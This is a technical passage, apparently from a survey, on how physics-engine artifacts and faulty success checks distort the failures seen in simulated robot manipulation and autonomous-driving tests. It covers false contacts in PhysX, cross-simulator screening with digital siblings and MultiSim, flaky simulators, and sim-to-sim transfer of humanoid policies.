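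SimuGuard replays an episode to test whether a flagged event decided the outcome. It rebuilds the scene from its seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step, because PhysX does not fully restore a saved state once bodies touch. Trajectories restored from a saved state drift apart by millimetres to centimetres. Replays from the start matched the recordings bit for bit. SimuGuard can then repeat the replay with one parameter changed, usually from 0.1 seconds before the first artifact. Everything before the change stays identical, so any later difference comes from the change.

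### Ejections in container tasks

Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the policy LingBot-VA failed in 190 of 2,060 episodes, and 52 of these failures (27%) contained an artifact. Of those 52, 40 came from five tasks that involve thin-walled containers such as baskets and bowls, where the policy failed 44 times in total. A second policy, HyVLA, showed the same pattern, with artifacts in 6 of its 10 failures on the same five tasks and in none of its 38 failures on six other tasks.

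RoboTwin's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. The script is given the exact position of every object, so poor perception cannot explain its failures. It failed in 22 scenes of the can task, and 16 of those failures contained an ejection. When Zhou and colleagues replayed those 16 with the ejection slowed down, 13 passed.

An artifact in a failed episode did not necessarily cause the failure. Nineteen successful LingBot-VA episodes on the five tasks also contained one, since an ejected object sometimes lands back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues therefore replayed all 40 failures with a limit of 1 metre per second on how fast PhysX could push the ejected object out of an overlap. The limit applied only to that object, for 0.3 seconds around the artifact. With this change, 21 of the 40 episodes succeeded. The limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without an artifact,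 so the limit itself is unlikely to turn failures into successes.

The other 19 failures are harder to classify. When the limit applied to every body until the end of the episode, 32 of the 40 passed instead of 21, but that version also changes later contacts unrelated to the ejection. A replay also reuses the recorded commands, although the policy might have acted differently if the can had stayed where it was. This probably explains why 10 of the 19 successes with an artifact failed when the short limit was on.

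These artifacts also did not recur consistently. In the 21 failures of the can task that contained an artifact, Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over from the replay one second before the ejection, with the physics unchanged. The policy succeeded in 10 of them, because slightly different movements often avoided the error. If a laboratory reran these candidates with new policy seeds, the failures would come and go, just as they would if the policy had a real weakness that appeared about half the time.

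### A false overlap of two centimetres

These ejections began when PhysX reported an overlap that did not exist. At the onset of the 99 artifacts on the can task, it reported a median overlap depth of 21.5 millimetres between the can and the basket. But in the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced in detail, the two collision pieces involved were a median of 15 millimetres apart when the step began, and the can moved less than a millimetre during the step.

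The error lies in how PhysX measures the distance between two convex pieces. It uses the Gilbert-Johnson-Keerthi algorithm, or GJK, which considers the set of all differences between a point of one piece and a point of the other. The distance between the pieces equals the distance from this set to the origin. GJK closes in on the nearest point through a sequence of small shapes, including segments and triangles. A triangle whose corners lie almost on a line causes numerical trouble, so the program replaces it with a segment. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, does this to a triangle with corners a, b and c if

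|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

with lengths in metres. The left side is four times the square of the triangle's area, so the test rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 18 millimetres gives 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ and fails, although its shape is perfectly good. In centimetres, the same triangle would pass easily.

Small pieces of a thin wall produce such triangles. In the episode where the can reached 22 metres per second, the piece of basket wall measured 12 by 20 by 15 millimetres. When PhysX rejects the triangle, the search ends early with two points that are not the closest ones. The next routine selects a face on the far side of a piece, and PhysX reports the gap plus that piece's thickness as if it were a depth. The solver removes this depth within one step, at several metres per second. Cutting a basket into more, smaller convex pieces makes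 its collision shape more accurate but probably also makes this error more common.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, so a right isosceles triangle fails only if its equal sides are shorter than about 0.35 millimetres. Zhou and colleagues fed 20 of the false contacts to PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. The code returned all 20 with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four real contacts kept their depth under both. A rerun in a newer version of PhysX would therefore have exposed this artifact, but a rerun on a second platform containing the old version would not have. SAPIEN, the platform that RoboTwin uses, still contained PhysX 5.3.1 in release 3.0.3.

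### Which changes stop the ejection

The false contact explains where the overlap comes from, but how violently the can is thrown depends on how the engine removes the overlap. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately. They placed RoboTwin's can at 300 poses in its basket, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 millimetres, and ran each scene for half a second without a robot. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres away.

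| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Median distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 | 73 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, overlap removal at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, overlap removal at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 2.8 |
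| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 3.8 |

A screen that randomizes the can's mass but not the overlap-removal speed would still produce the ejection. Randomizing many parameters therefore offers little protection if the one that drives the artifact is left out. Adding solver iterations, which an engineer might try to make the physics more accurate, nearly doubles the exit speed.

Moving the scene to MuJoCo cuts the share of thrown cans from 91% to 5%, even if nobody knows which parameter is responsible. This is the best direct evidence that a second engine can expose an artifact. But the result also depends on the engine's settings. With a time constant of 8 milliseconds, the shortest that MuJoCo allows at this step length, the share rises to 42%. Bullet is similarly sensitive. From an overlap of 20 millimetres, it pushes the can out at about 1 metre per second by default and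 at about 10 metres per second with stronger error correction. A laboratory that stiffens the contacts in its second engine to match the first may therefore reproduce the artifact.

The test starts from real overlaps, so it does not show whether MuJoCo would report the false one. It also involves no policy, and it does not measure how often complete candidate failures of this kind would disappear in MuJoCo.

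In replays of whole episodes, success or failure alone was a poor guide to the cause. Zhou and colleagues replayed the same 21 failures of the can task, introducing one change just before the first artifact. Of these, 18 succeeded with the overlap-removal limit on every body, 14 with a heavier can and 12 with more solver iterations. The can's speed distinguished the changes much better. Across these failures and the 16 successes with an artifact, its median peak speed was 1.4 metres per second with the limit, 3.7 with the heavier can and 11.2 with more iterations. In many of the new successes, the solver probably still threw the can, which happened to land in an acceptable place. When applied from the first step of the episode, all the changes also turned failures without an artifact into successes.

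New runs, in which the policy chose its actions again, were no easier to interpret. Making the can ten times heavier raised LingBot-VA's successes on the can task from 67 to 86 of 90. A laboratory might conclude from this that the policy has trouble with light cans. Keeping the overlap-removal limit on for whole episodes cut LingBot-VA's successes on a task with other objects and a basket from 18 to 10 of 20. A screen that saves each object's peak speed along with the verdict could catch some of these cases.

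### The repaired engine and a real robot

Zhou and colleagues then changed only the faulty threshold and reran the policies. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to zero. The repair made little difference on 39 other tasks, where 719 of 780 episodes succeeded, compared with 721 before.

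LingBot-VA was scored on 83 scenes in both the released engine and the repaired one. It failed in eight of these scenes in the released engine but succeeded in all eight in the repaired one, so a screen that used the repaired version as its second engine would have rejected all eight failures. In two other scenes, it succeeded in the released engine and failed in the repaired one, which gives a rough idea of how much chance affects the results when each scene runs only once.

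The repair also brought the ranking of five models closer to their ranking on a real two-armed robot.

| Model | Released engine | Repaired engine | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 23 of 30 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 21 of 30 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 20 of 30 |
| StarVLA | 60 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 10 of 30 |

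Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. This increase depends on very small differences. LingBot-VLA and HyVLA are one success apart in the repaired engine and one apart on the robot. HyVLA later succeeded in 196 of 200 further episodes in the repaired engine, and counting those would move it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to 0.87. The robot also performed only three tasks, after extra training on real demonstrations. The main limitation is that the comparison uses average success rates, so it does not show that the failures left in the repaired engine would happen on the robot.

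On RoboDojo, a benchmark with published robot results, removing the artifacts did not change the ranking of the eight models, and the correlation with real success rates stayed at 0.81. On this benchmark, artifacts affect too few episodes that would otherwise succeed to explain the gap between simulation and reality.

### The detector on other benchmarks

On the can task, five engineers watched clips without knowing where they came from. They judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible, but none of the 20 control clips chosen to look similar. The detector did much worse on benchmarks with more varied scenes. A person who checked the flagged episodes found a real artifact in only 26% of them on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo. Typical false alarms on RoboLab were a shelf rack sliding on the table and fruit that overlapped its plate at the start of the episode.

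Most flagged failures on these two benchmarks contain no artifact of this kind, so the flags are more useful for choosing which episodes a person should watch than for discarding failures automatically. The detector misses little, since only one of 200 unflagged episodes contained an implausible motion. On RoboDojo, keeping only the flags with deep contacts raised precision from 30% to 65% and retained 71% of the real artifacts.

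These audits also found false contacts with other causes. When RoboDojo runs PhysX on a GPU, the engine sometimes reports that a tube is about 13 millimetres deep in the top of a rack, and throws the tube. PhysX on a CPU finds no overlap in the same state. The faulty GJK threshold does not cause this error. In one episode of the LIBERO benchmark, MuJoCo also reported a false contact, placing a mug 243 millimetres deep in the plate of a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug flew out of the gripper and the episode failed.

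Artifacts were rarer on the MuJoCo benchmarks, with 7 in 700 episodes, than on RoboTwin, where LingBot-VA had 80 in 2,060. The tasks and policies differ, so these rates are not a fair comparison of the engines, but they show that both engines can produce false overlaps. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether both produce one in the same scene, which is what matters for a screen.

### Failures without a flag

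Tracing can establish that a particular failure is an artifact, and few other methods are as conclusive about a single candidate. In the clearest cases, the engine reports an overlap that is absent from the geometry, the object gains speed without touching the robot, and the same motor commands succeed when the engine removes the overlap slowly.

But tracing can't establish that the remaining failures are real. SimuGuard flagged no artifact in 138 of LingBot-VA's failures on RoboTwin, but it detects only objects that suddenly move too fast. If the simulated fingers have too little friction, the can slips out of the gripper at an ordinary speed and SimuGuard doesn't flag it. The one artifact it missed in the RoboLab review was a remote control stuck to an open gripper. Zhou and colleagues then wrote a separate rule for such cases, which flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. In half of the 20 they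 checked, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

They also replayed all the LingBot-VA episodes from the five container tasks in the repaired engine, using the recorded commands. Three of the four unflagged failures passed, but 27 of 197 unflagged successes failed. The new threshold slightly alters ordinary contacts during the grasp, and fixed commands cannot correct for the difference. The three failures may have passed for this reason, rather than because the detector had missed artifacts.

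### Errors in the success check

Some failures come from an error in the program that scores the episode, with no physical error involved. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits the success checks of 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model compares each task's instruction with the code of its check and proposes scenes where the two might disagree. It then builds each scene in the simulator and runs the original check. A second model sees the instruction, the images and the check's verdict, but not the code, and decides whether the verdict is wrong.

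The first model proposed 568 scenes, and the check gave the predicted verdict in 183. After visual review and removing duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. Forty are phantom successes, in which the check accepts a task the robot has not done, and 21 are silent failures, in which the check rejects a task the robot has done.

| | RoboTwin 2.0 | RoboCasa365 | RoboDojo |
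|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom successes | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| Silent failures | 11 | 1 | 9 |

Silent failures enter the candidate list directly. RoboDojo rejects a digit 8 placed with a half-turn rotation, although it looks the same either way up. RoboTwin rejects a stapler that lies on its mat but is turned by 5 degrees. It also rejects a cup standing on its coaster if the policy's last gripper command was 0.7, because the check requires more than 0.8. If a laboratory copies such a rule into a second engine, the failure will persist there, and changing the friction, lighting or policy seed is unlikely to remove it.

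Song and colleagues scored the same episodes with the original checks and with repaired ones to see how often this happens with real policies. On RoboTwin, the repaired checks reclassified at most 3.9% of any policy's failures as successes, and none of LingBot-VA's. On RoboDojo, the figure ranged from 1% to 13%, but only tasks with a known defect were included. Silent failures are therefore a small share of candidates on RoboTwin but could be a noticeable share elsewhere. A person could remove many of them before the first rerun by checking each candidate's final images. The automated audit costs 78 cents and takes 18 minutes per task.

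Phantom successes hide real failures from the search, and some of them depend on the engine. In RoboTwin's bell-pressing task, the check accepts any contact point that the engine lists between the gripper and the bell, even across an air gap of up to 2 centimetres. This matches the settings Zhou and colleagues describe, in which PhysX lists contacts between shapes less than 2 centimetres apart. When the check required actual touch, the X-VLA policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%. In an engine that lists contacts only at smaller gaps, the original check would reject many of the same episodes. The laboratory's control scenes would then fail, and the laboratory might look for a mistake in the rebuilt scene when the scoring rule was at fault.

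### Engines compared on simple scenes

Researchers have also compared physics engines directly, without a policy or a benchmark. Tom Erez, Yuval Tassa and Emanuel Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX in 2015, and Zhou and colleagues cite their work as evidence that engines disagree on the same scenes. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes an early comparison of this kind: when the time step is too long for engines to remain stable, they "effectively simulate a different physics model which can no longer hold the object". The time step alone can therefore cause a simulated robot to drop an object. Repeating a candidate with half the time step is one of the easiest reruns because it doesn't require rebuilding the scene.

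When two complete engines disagree, the cause could be anything from collision detection to the contact law. *Contact Models in Robotics* isolates the effect of the contact solver by reimplementing several engines' solvers on top of the same code for motion and collisions. It concludes that some common approximations can severely widen the gap between simulation and reality. It also notes that different sets of contact forces may produce the same motion, as with a four-legged table that could stand on three legs. Two engines can therefore agree on how an object moves but disagree on the forces, which could affect a success check that uses force to decide whether the gripper is still holding the object.

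Neither kind of comparison shows which engine is closer to reality. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* tests this using recordings of 550 throws of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each of three engines, the paper searches for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduce the recordings, then reports the remaining errors.

| Engine | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) | Best-fitting friction |
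|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.36 |

A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18. The best value is twice that in Bullet and about half that in Drake, because the coefficient partly compensates for each engine's other approximations. A laboratory that uses the measured value in every engine therefore leaves some engines further from their best performance than others. Predictions were quite sensitive to this coefficient because the cube slid a lot.

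The average errors are moderate, but a small error can change the outcome. Drake and Bullet made the cube bounce too little, so the simulated cube sometimes slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on a different face. On some throws, all three engines were inaccurate. In these throws, an edge or corner often struck the table while sliding, but the researchers found no property that cleanly separated them from the rest.

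In the same work, two engines, Drake and MuJoCo, shared an error. In recorded jumps of Cassie, a two-legged robot, both exaggerated a twist of the body when the robot landed on the rear of its feet. The likely reason is that both engines computed contact at single points, while real feet touch the ground over an area and can resist twisting.

### A newer test with Newton

In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test for manipulation with current engines. They recorded a real two-armed robot handling a kettle, a box of gum, a sponge, a shuttlecock and a pen, and replayed the recorded commands in MuJoCo 3.10, Newton 1.4 and PhysX. They first adjusted the objects' contact parameters in MuJoCo, then carried the values over to the other two engines.

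MuJoCo and Newton completed all five tasks. PhysX completed the first two, but it failed to lift the sponge, and the shuttlecock and the pen rolled away before the gripper closed. PhysX had lifted the sponge before the parameters were adjusted, so calibrating a scene in one engine can create a failure in another. The adjustment reduced the sponge's average position error from 35 to 21 millimetres in MuJoCo but increased it from 26 to 525 millimetres in PhysX.

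A second engine should expose failures like these three, since they occurred in one engine and not on the real robot. The transfer to PhysX seems to have lost the resistance to rolling and twisting, so the PhysX solver itself was probably not the cause. When Yang and colleagues removed this resistance from MuJoCo, the shuttlecock and the pen rolled away there as well. After they added strong rotational damping to those two objects and softer finger contacts for the sponge, PhysX completed all three tasks. They regard the pen's damping as an adjustment to the engine, not a measured property of pens.

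The agreement between MuJoCo and Newton adds little evidence, because Newton ran MuJoCo's contact model in this test. A laboratory that screens MuJoCo failures in Newton with the same configuration would be using the same contact model twice. The evidence is also limited because the test had only one real recording per object and used commands that could not be adjusted in response to what happened.

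In the stress test with the can, MuJoCo's softer default contact prevented most ejections. For tight fits, however, soft contact can be less realistic. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that it can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. If a policy fails to insert a peg in PhysX but succeeds in MuJoCo, the failure may well occur on hardware too, and a screen that requires both engines to agree would discard it.

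## Evidence from running the same test in several simulators

Most studies that run complete tests in several simulators concern driving software. A short list of points can describe a road, so researchers can rebuild a road in another simulator far more easily than a basket cut into 54 collision pieces. The driving studies measure how often a failure persists in another simulator, or how well two simulators together predict the failures in a third. None checked its results on a physical vehicle.

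### Digital siblings

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested lane-keeping neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call digital siblings. BeamNG models a car as masses joined by springs, so its body can deform, while Udacity uses PhysX and rigid bodies. As a reference, they used a third simulator, a digital twin of the Donkey Car, which is a one-sixteenth-scale electric car. In earlier work, three lane-keeping networks had produced statistically indistinguishable distributions of steering angles on the real car and in its twin. That result is encouraging, but it does not show that the real car and its twin leave the lane on the same roads.

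Each test is a two-lane road, and the network fails if the car leaves its lane. A search program generated roads separately in BeamNG and Udacity, favouring those on which the car came closest to the edge or crossed it, and sorted them into a grid by number of turns and sharpest curvature. Biagiola and colleagues then ran BeamNG's roads in Udacity and Udacity's in BeamNG, so that every road had results from both simulators. For each cell of the grid, they multiplied the share of roads on which the network failed in BeamNG by the share on which it failed in Udacity.

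In one cell, where the roads had three turns, the network failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero. The network did not fail in the twin either. In another cell, where the roads had a single sharp turn, the network failed on every road in both siblings and on half of them in the twin.

The study covered three networks, Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each had two versions, one trained on plain simulator images and one on images that another network had translated to look like photographs of a real track. The table shows how closely the failure frequencies in the siblings correlated, cell by cell, with those in the twin.

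| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, translated | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The pair of simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, did better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases, but mostly by a small margin. In one of the other two, the pair did worse than both. The correlation averaged over all six cases is 0.55 for the pair, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity.

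Biagiola and colleagues also used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores identified cells in which the network failed at least once in the twin. The pair again came first in four of six cases, though not the same four. The averages were 0.60 for the pair, 0.58 for BeamNG and 0.50 for Udacity. The pair's main benefit is therefore that it reduces the risk of relying on the worse simulator, which has some value because a laboratory without a reference can't tell which simulator is worse.

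Even this advantage depends on what the laboratory measures. Biagiola and colleagues repeated the comparison using the car's largest distance from the lane centre instead of the failure frequency, and took the smaller of the two siblings' values. In all six cases, BeamNG alone then correlated better with the twin's failures than the pair did.

Combining the simulators may help because their steering errors partly cancelled out in these tests. On translated images, Dave-2 made smaller errors in BeamNG than in the twin, and larger ones in Udacity. The pooled errors fell in between and matched the twin better than either set alone. Biagiola and colleagues had chosen these two simulators partly because their different game engines and physics might make them complementary.

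The result is hard to apply to single candidates because the scores describe cells. It shows that two simulators can find the kinds of road that cause problems in a third, but not that a failure on a particular road will recur there. The networks had also trained on equal numbers of images from all three simulators, including the twin, whereas a robot policy often has to run in a second simulator that it wasn't trained on.

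### A search that looks for agreement

Digital siblings compare their results only after both searches have ended, by which time each search may have spent hours on roads that fail in just one simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, moved the comparison into the search. Their program, MultiSim, drives every new road in two simulators and gives it four scores:

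F(x) = (f₁(x), f₂(x), f_d(x), f_a(x))

Here x is a road, described by the angles and lengths of its five segments. The scores f₁ and f₂ measure how far the car strays from the lane centre in each simulator, f_d is the difference between these deviations, and f_a is the distance between the road and those already in an archive. The search looks for roads with large deviations, a small difference and a large distance from the archive. A genetic algorithm keeps the roads that score best on this combination, exchanges segments between them, changes an angle or a length at random, and tests the new roads in both simulators.

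A deviation of more than 2.2 metres counts as a failure, and each simulation stops at 3 metres. Two clear failures therefore receive nearly the same deviation score, so f_d hardly penalizes them. Two faultless drives also agree, so agreement alone could not guide the search towards failures.

Sorokin and colleagues ran MultiSim on three networks: Dave-2, a vision transformer (ViT), and TCP, which also receives the planned route. The simulators were BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey, which had served as the digital twin in the earlier study. Each search used two simulators and left the third for checking.

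To check the results, Sorokin and colleagues randomly picked three failing roads from each cell that contained failures. They ran each road five times in the simulator that had not been used in the search, and counted the failure as valid, meaning simulator-agnostic, only if the car left its lane in all five runs. They assume that a failure seen in all three simulators is a true defect of the network, but they had no physical car to test this.

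On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The comparison with digital siblings is fair because both methods search in two simulators and have their failures checked in one. Failures from single-simulator searches were checked in two simulators and had to recur in all ten runs. A road that makes the network fail in 90% of runs in any simulator would pass a five-run check 59% of the time and a ten-run check 35% of the time. In this example, the longer check alone produces a 24-point gap, about as large as the gap between MultiSim and the single-simulator searches. Some of MultiSim's advantage may be real, but the averages do not show how much.

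A higher share of valid failures did not always mean a higher number of them. For Dave-2, searching with Udacity alone found the most valid failures, and the best pair of simulators found about as many. BeamNG and Udacity together found significantly fewer than either did alone. Every search had the same time budget, so searches that ran each road in two simulators tested fewer roads. But for TCP, two of the three pairs found more valid failures than the single-simulator searches.

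The time to the first valid failure varied in the same way. For Dave-2, BeamNG and Donkey together needed 40% of their budget on average, while the single simulators needed 22% to 26%. For TCP, BeamNG and Udacity together needed 31%, while the single simulators needed 59% to 80%.

A laboratory could instead search in one simulator and discard the invalid failures afterwards. This can add little time. Sorokin and colleagues spent about 1,395 hours on their searches and a little over 25 hours checking more than 6,000 failing tests. Checking could take a larger share of the time for a robot task in which each rerun is slow or each scene takes days to rebuild.

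### Why one pair scored 99% and 25%

The share of failures that were valid averaged 70% but varied widely. In searches using BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures found for Dave-2 were valid, compared with 98% for ViT and only 25% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, TCP had a higher rate than Dave-2, at 80% compared with 55%.

Sharing a game engine does not seem to explain the spread in validity. Udacity and Donkey both run on Unity, so a shared flaw could produce the same false failure in both. If this explained the spread, validity would be high whenever one of them searched for failures and the other checked them. Both pairs above met that condition, since Udacity checked the failures from BeamNG and Donkey, and Donkey checked those from BeamNG and Udacity. Yet for Dave-2 one pair scored 99% and the other 55%, and for TCP the order was reversed.

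The remaining pair, Udacity and Donkey, shares the Unity engine. Failures found by searching with this pair were checked in BeamNG, so an error specific to Unity should have led to many invalid failures. For ViT, however, the pair's validity did not differ significantly from that of BeamNG and Donkey. In the digital siblings study, BeamNG also predicted Donkey's failures better than Udacity did in five of six cases, despite the engine Udacity and Donkey share. Shared engines may still cause shared artifacts, but they cannot account for this pattern.

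Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in Udacity cannot steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. On a tight curve, it may leave the lane whatever the network does. Almost any failure found on such a road would then recur in Udacity, and the 99% would be due more to the car's limited steering than to the quality of the search.

Sharp roads on which the network had succeeded in both BeamNG and Donkey would make a good control. If the network failed on most of them in Udacity, Udacity's agreement would mean little. Before the study, Sorokin and colleagues ran 16 roads ten times each in every simulator, and no network failed on any of them. But those roads had a curvature of at most 0.19, and the searches reached sharper curves.

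Weak steering cannot be the whole explanation, because three quarters of the failures that BeamNG and Donkey found for TCP did not recur in Udacity. That figure is very uncertain, since the search found only about four valid failures per run. TCP turns the wheel harder in curves than the other networks, which might compensate for a car that responds weakly. Sorokin and colleagues instead propose that BeamNG and Donkey differ most in how the cars move, and so expose control errors, while BeamNG and Udacity differ most in their images, and so expose perception errors. They did not test this. Under either explanation, a laboratory cannot rely on the same second simulator for every policy.

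The disagreements that Sorokin and colleagues examined by hand looked like quirks of particular simulators. In BeamNG, Dave-2 sometimes drifted into the left lane on segments shorter than 15 metres that were followed by a left turn, but in Donkey it stayed in its lane. Cars in BeamNG also often changed lanes near the end of the road, possibly because of how the simulator draws it.

### Predicting disagreement

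Sorokin and colleagues then tried to screen out disagreements before running the simulations. They collected roads on which BeamNG and Donkey had agreed and roads on which they had disagreed, about 580 of each for Dave-2. Some came from a search modified to look for disagreement. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict disagreement from the shape of the road alone. MultiSim then skipped every new road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 70%.

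The predictor ranked a randomly chosen disagreement above a randomly chosen agreement 81% to 89% of the time, depending on the network. Its effect on the search was uneven.

| Network | Valid failures per run, without and with predictor | Validity, without and with predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 23.0 → 25.3 | 98.5% → 92.9% |
| ViT | 15.5 → 15.8 | 98.1% → 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 → 8.3 | 25.9% → 44.3% |

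Sorokin and colleagues report an average gain of about 38% in valid failures, but nearly all of it comes from TCP, where the pair had done badly and each average is based on six runs. The predictor had few invalid failures to remove where almost every failure was already valid.

The map of predicted disagreements is perhaps more informative than the gain. In the search on Dave-2, the predicted disagreements lay between the cells where the network failed and those where it succeeded. Near this boundary the car barely stays in its lane or barely leaves it, so a small difference in steering or friction is enough to reverse the result. A disagreement there need not be due to an error in either simulator. A screen that keeps only failures on which the simulators agree will tend to select those far from the boundary, which are the most severe in simulation.

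### Simulators that disagree with themselves

Two simulators can also appear to disagree because each one's results vary between runs of the same test. A test is called flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without being changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) looked for flaky tests in two open-source driving simulators and five test setups. According to Biagiola and colleagues, Amini's team found that flakiness was common and could significantly change the results of randomized test methods. The team also trained classifiers to recognize a flaky test from only a few runs.

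Estimates of how many simulation tests are flaky, meaning that their results change between identical runs, vary widely. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that about a third of their scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), which reports this figure, lists simulator bugs and the rendering engine among the causes. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure, and they excluded those tests from their data. Fixing the random seed does not eliminate flakiness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* lists physics computation, image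 rendering and the order in which parallel processes finish as sources of variation.

If a candidate fails in 70% of runs in each of two simulators, the simulators agree perfectly about it, yet a single run in each will give different results 42% of the time. MultiSim's rule of five failures in five runs will reject the candidate 83% of the time in the second simulator, and would do so equally often in the first if applied there. A laboratory can measure this effect by running each candidate as often in the original engine as in the new one. Rejections in the new engine are evidence of a difference between engines only to the extent that they exceed those in the original engine under the same rule.

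### One pedestrian detector in two simulators

Communication between a simulator and the software under test can add another difference. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, which warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They reduced the scene to a car on a straight road and a pedestrian crossing from the right, and worked for two months with the lead developer of the original PreScan tests to move the tests to Pro-SiVIC.

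PreScan exchanged data with PeVi in lockstep, but Pro-SiVIC sent a message every 40 milliseconds without waiting for a reply, and about a fifth of these messages never reached PeVi. Borg and colleagues therefore ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result. Without the repetitions, a laboratory could easily have mistaken a lost message for a difference in physics or a weakness in the detector.

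Borg and colleagues searched for safety violations in each simulator by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction. They counted a collision or near miss as a violation if PeVi had failed to detect the pedestrian. They found violations in both simulators, but when they ran the same scenarios in both, the violations and the movements of cars and pedestrians differed notably.

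They also looked for general conditions under which PeVi fails. The only one that held in both simulators was that PeVi probably violates its safety requirement when the car drives faster than 72 kilometres per hour, in a search that went up to 90. This is plausible because a faster car leaves less time for detection, but it is much less specific than a list of dangerous scenarios. For a robot, the equivalent would be finding that a policy tends to drop heavy cans in every engine, even though the scenes that end in a drop differ between engines. The laboratory could then focus its hardware trials on heavy cans in general, without relying on any single simulated scene.

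### Humanoid policies in a second engine

Robotics laboratories already use second physics engines, but mostly to test whole policies. Developers of humanoid robots typically train a policy in thousands of parallel simulations, often in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim, and many then run it in MuJoCo before trying it on a real robot. This sim-to-sim test can expose a policy that relies on a peculiarity of its training engine, because the simulated robot will often fall over in another engine, without any damage to hardware. HumanoidVerse, a software framework, exists partly to make switching between simulators easier.

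Developers also use results from a single engine as training rewards. In *RL from Physical Feedback*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a program that turns text into motions for a humanoid. A separate policy tries to perform each motion in Isaac Gym, the simulator in which it was trained, and the program earns a reward if the attempt succeeds. If an error in Isaac Gym makes the simulated robot fall, the program will learn to avoid a motion that a real robot might be able to perform.

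Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained humanoid policies in several simulators at the same time. They used 14 recorded motions and counted an attempt as failed if the average position error of the robot's body exceeded half a metre at any moment. They also tested policies trained in only one simulator, with these success rates:

| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
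|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Isaac Sim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

These policies did very well in the simulator they were trained in but often failed in others. As with the driving simulators, sharing a physics engine did not guarantee agreement. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim are both NVIDIA platforms built around PhysX, yet policies transferred less successfully between them than between Isaac Sim and Genesis. Differences in motor models, controller settings or the robot model rebuilt in each simulator could matter more than the solver, although Lei and colleagues tried to align all of these.

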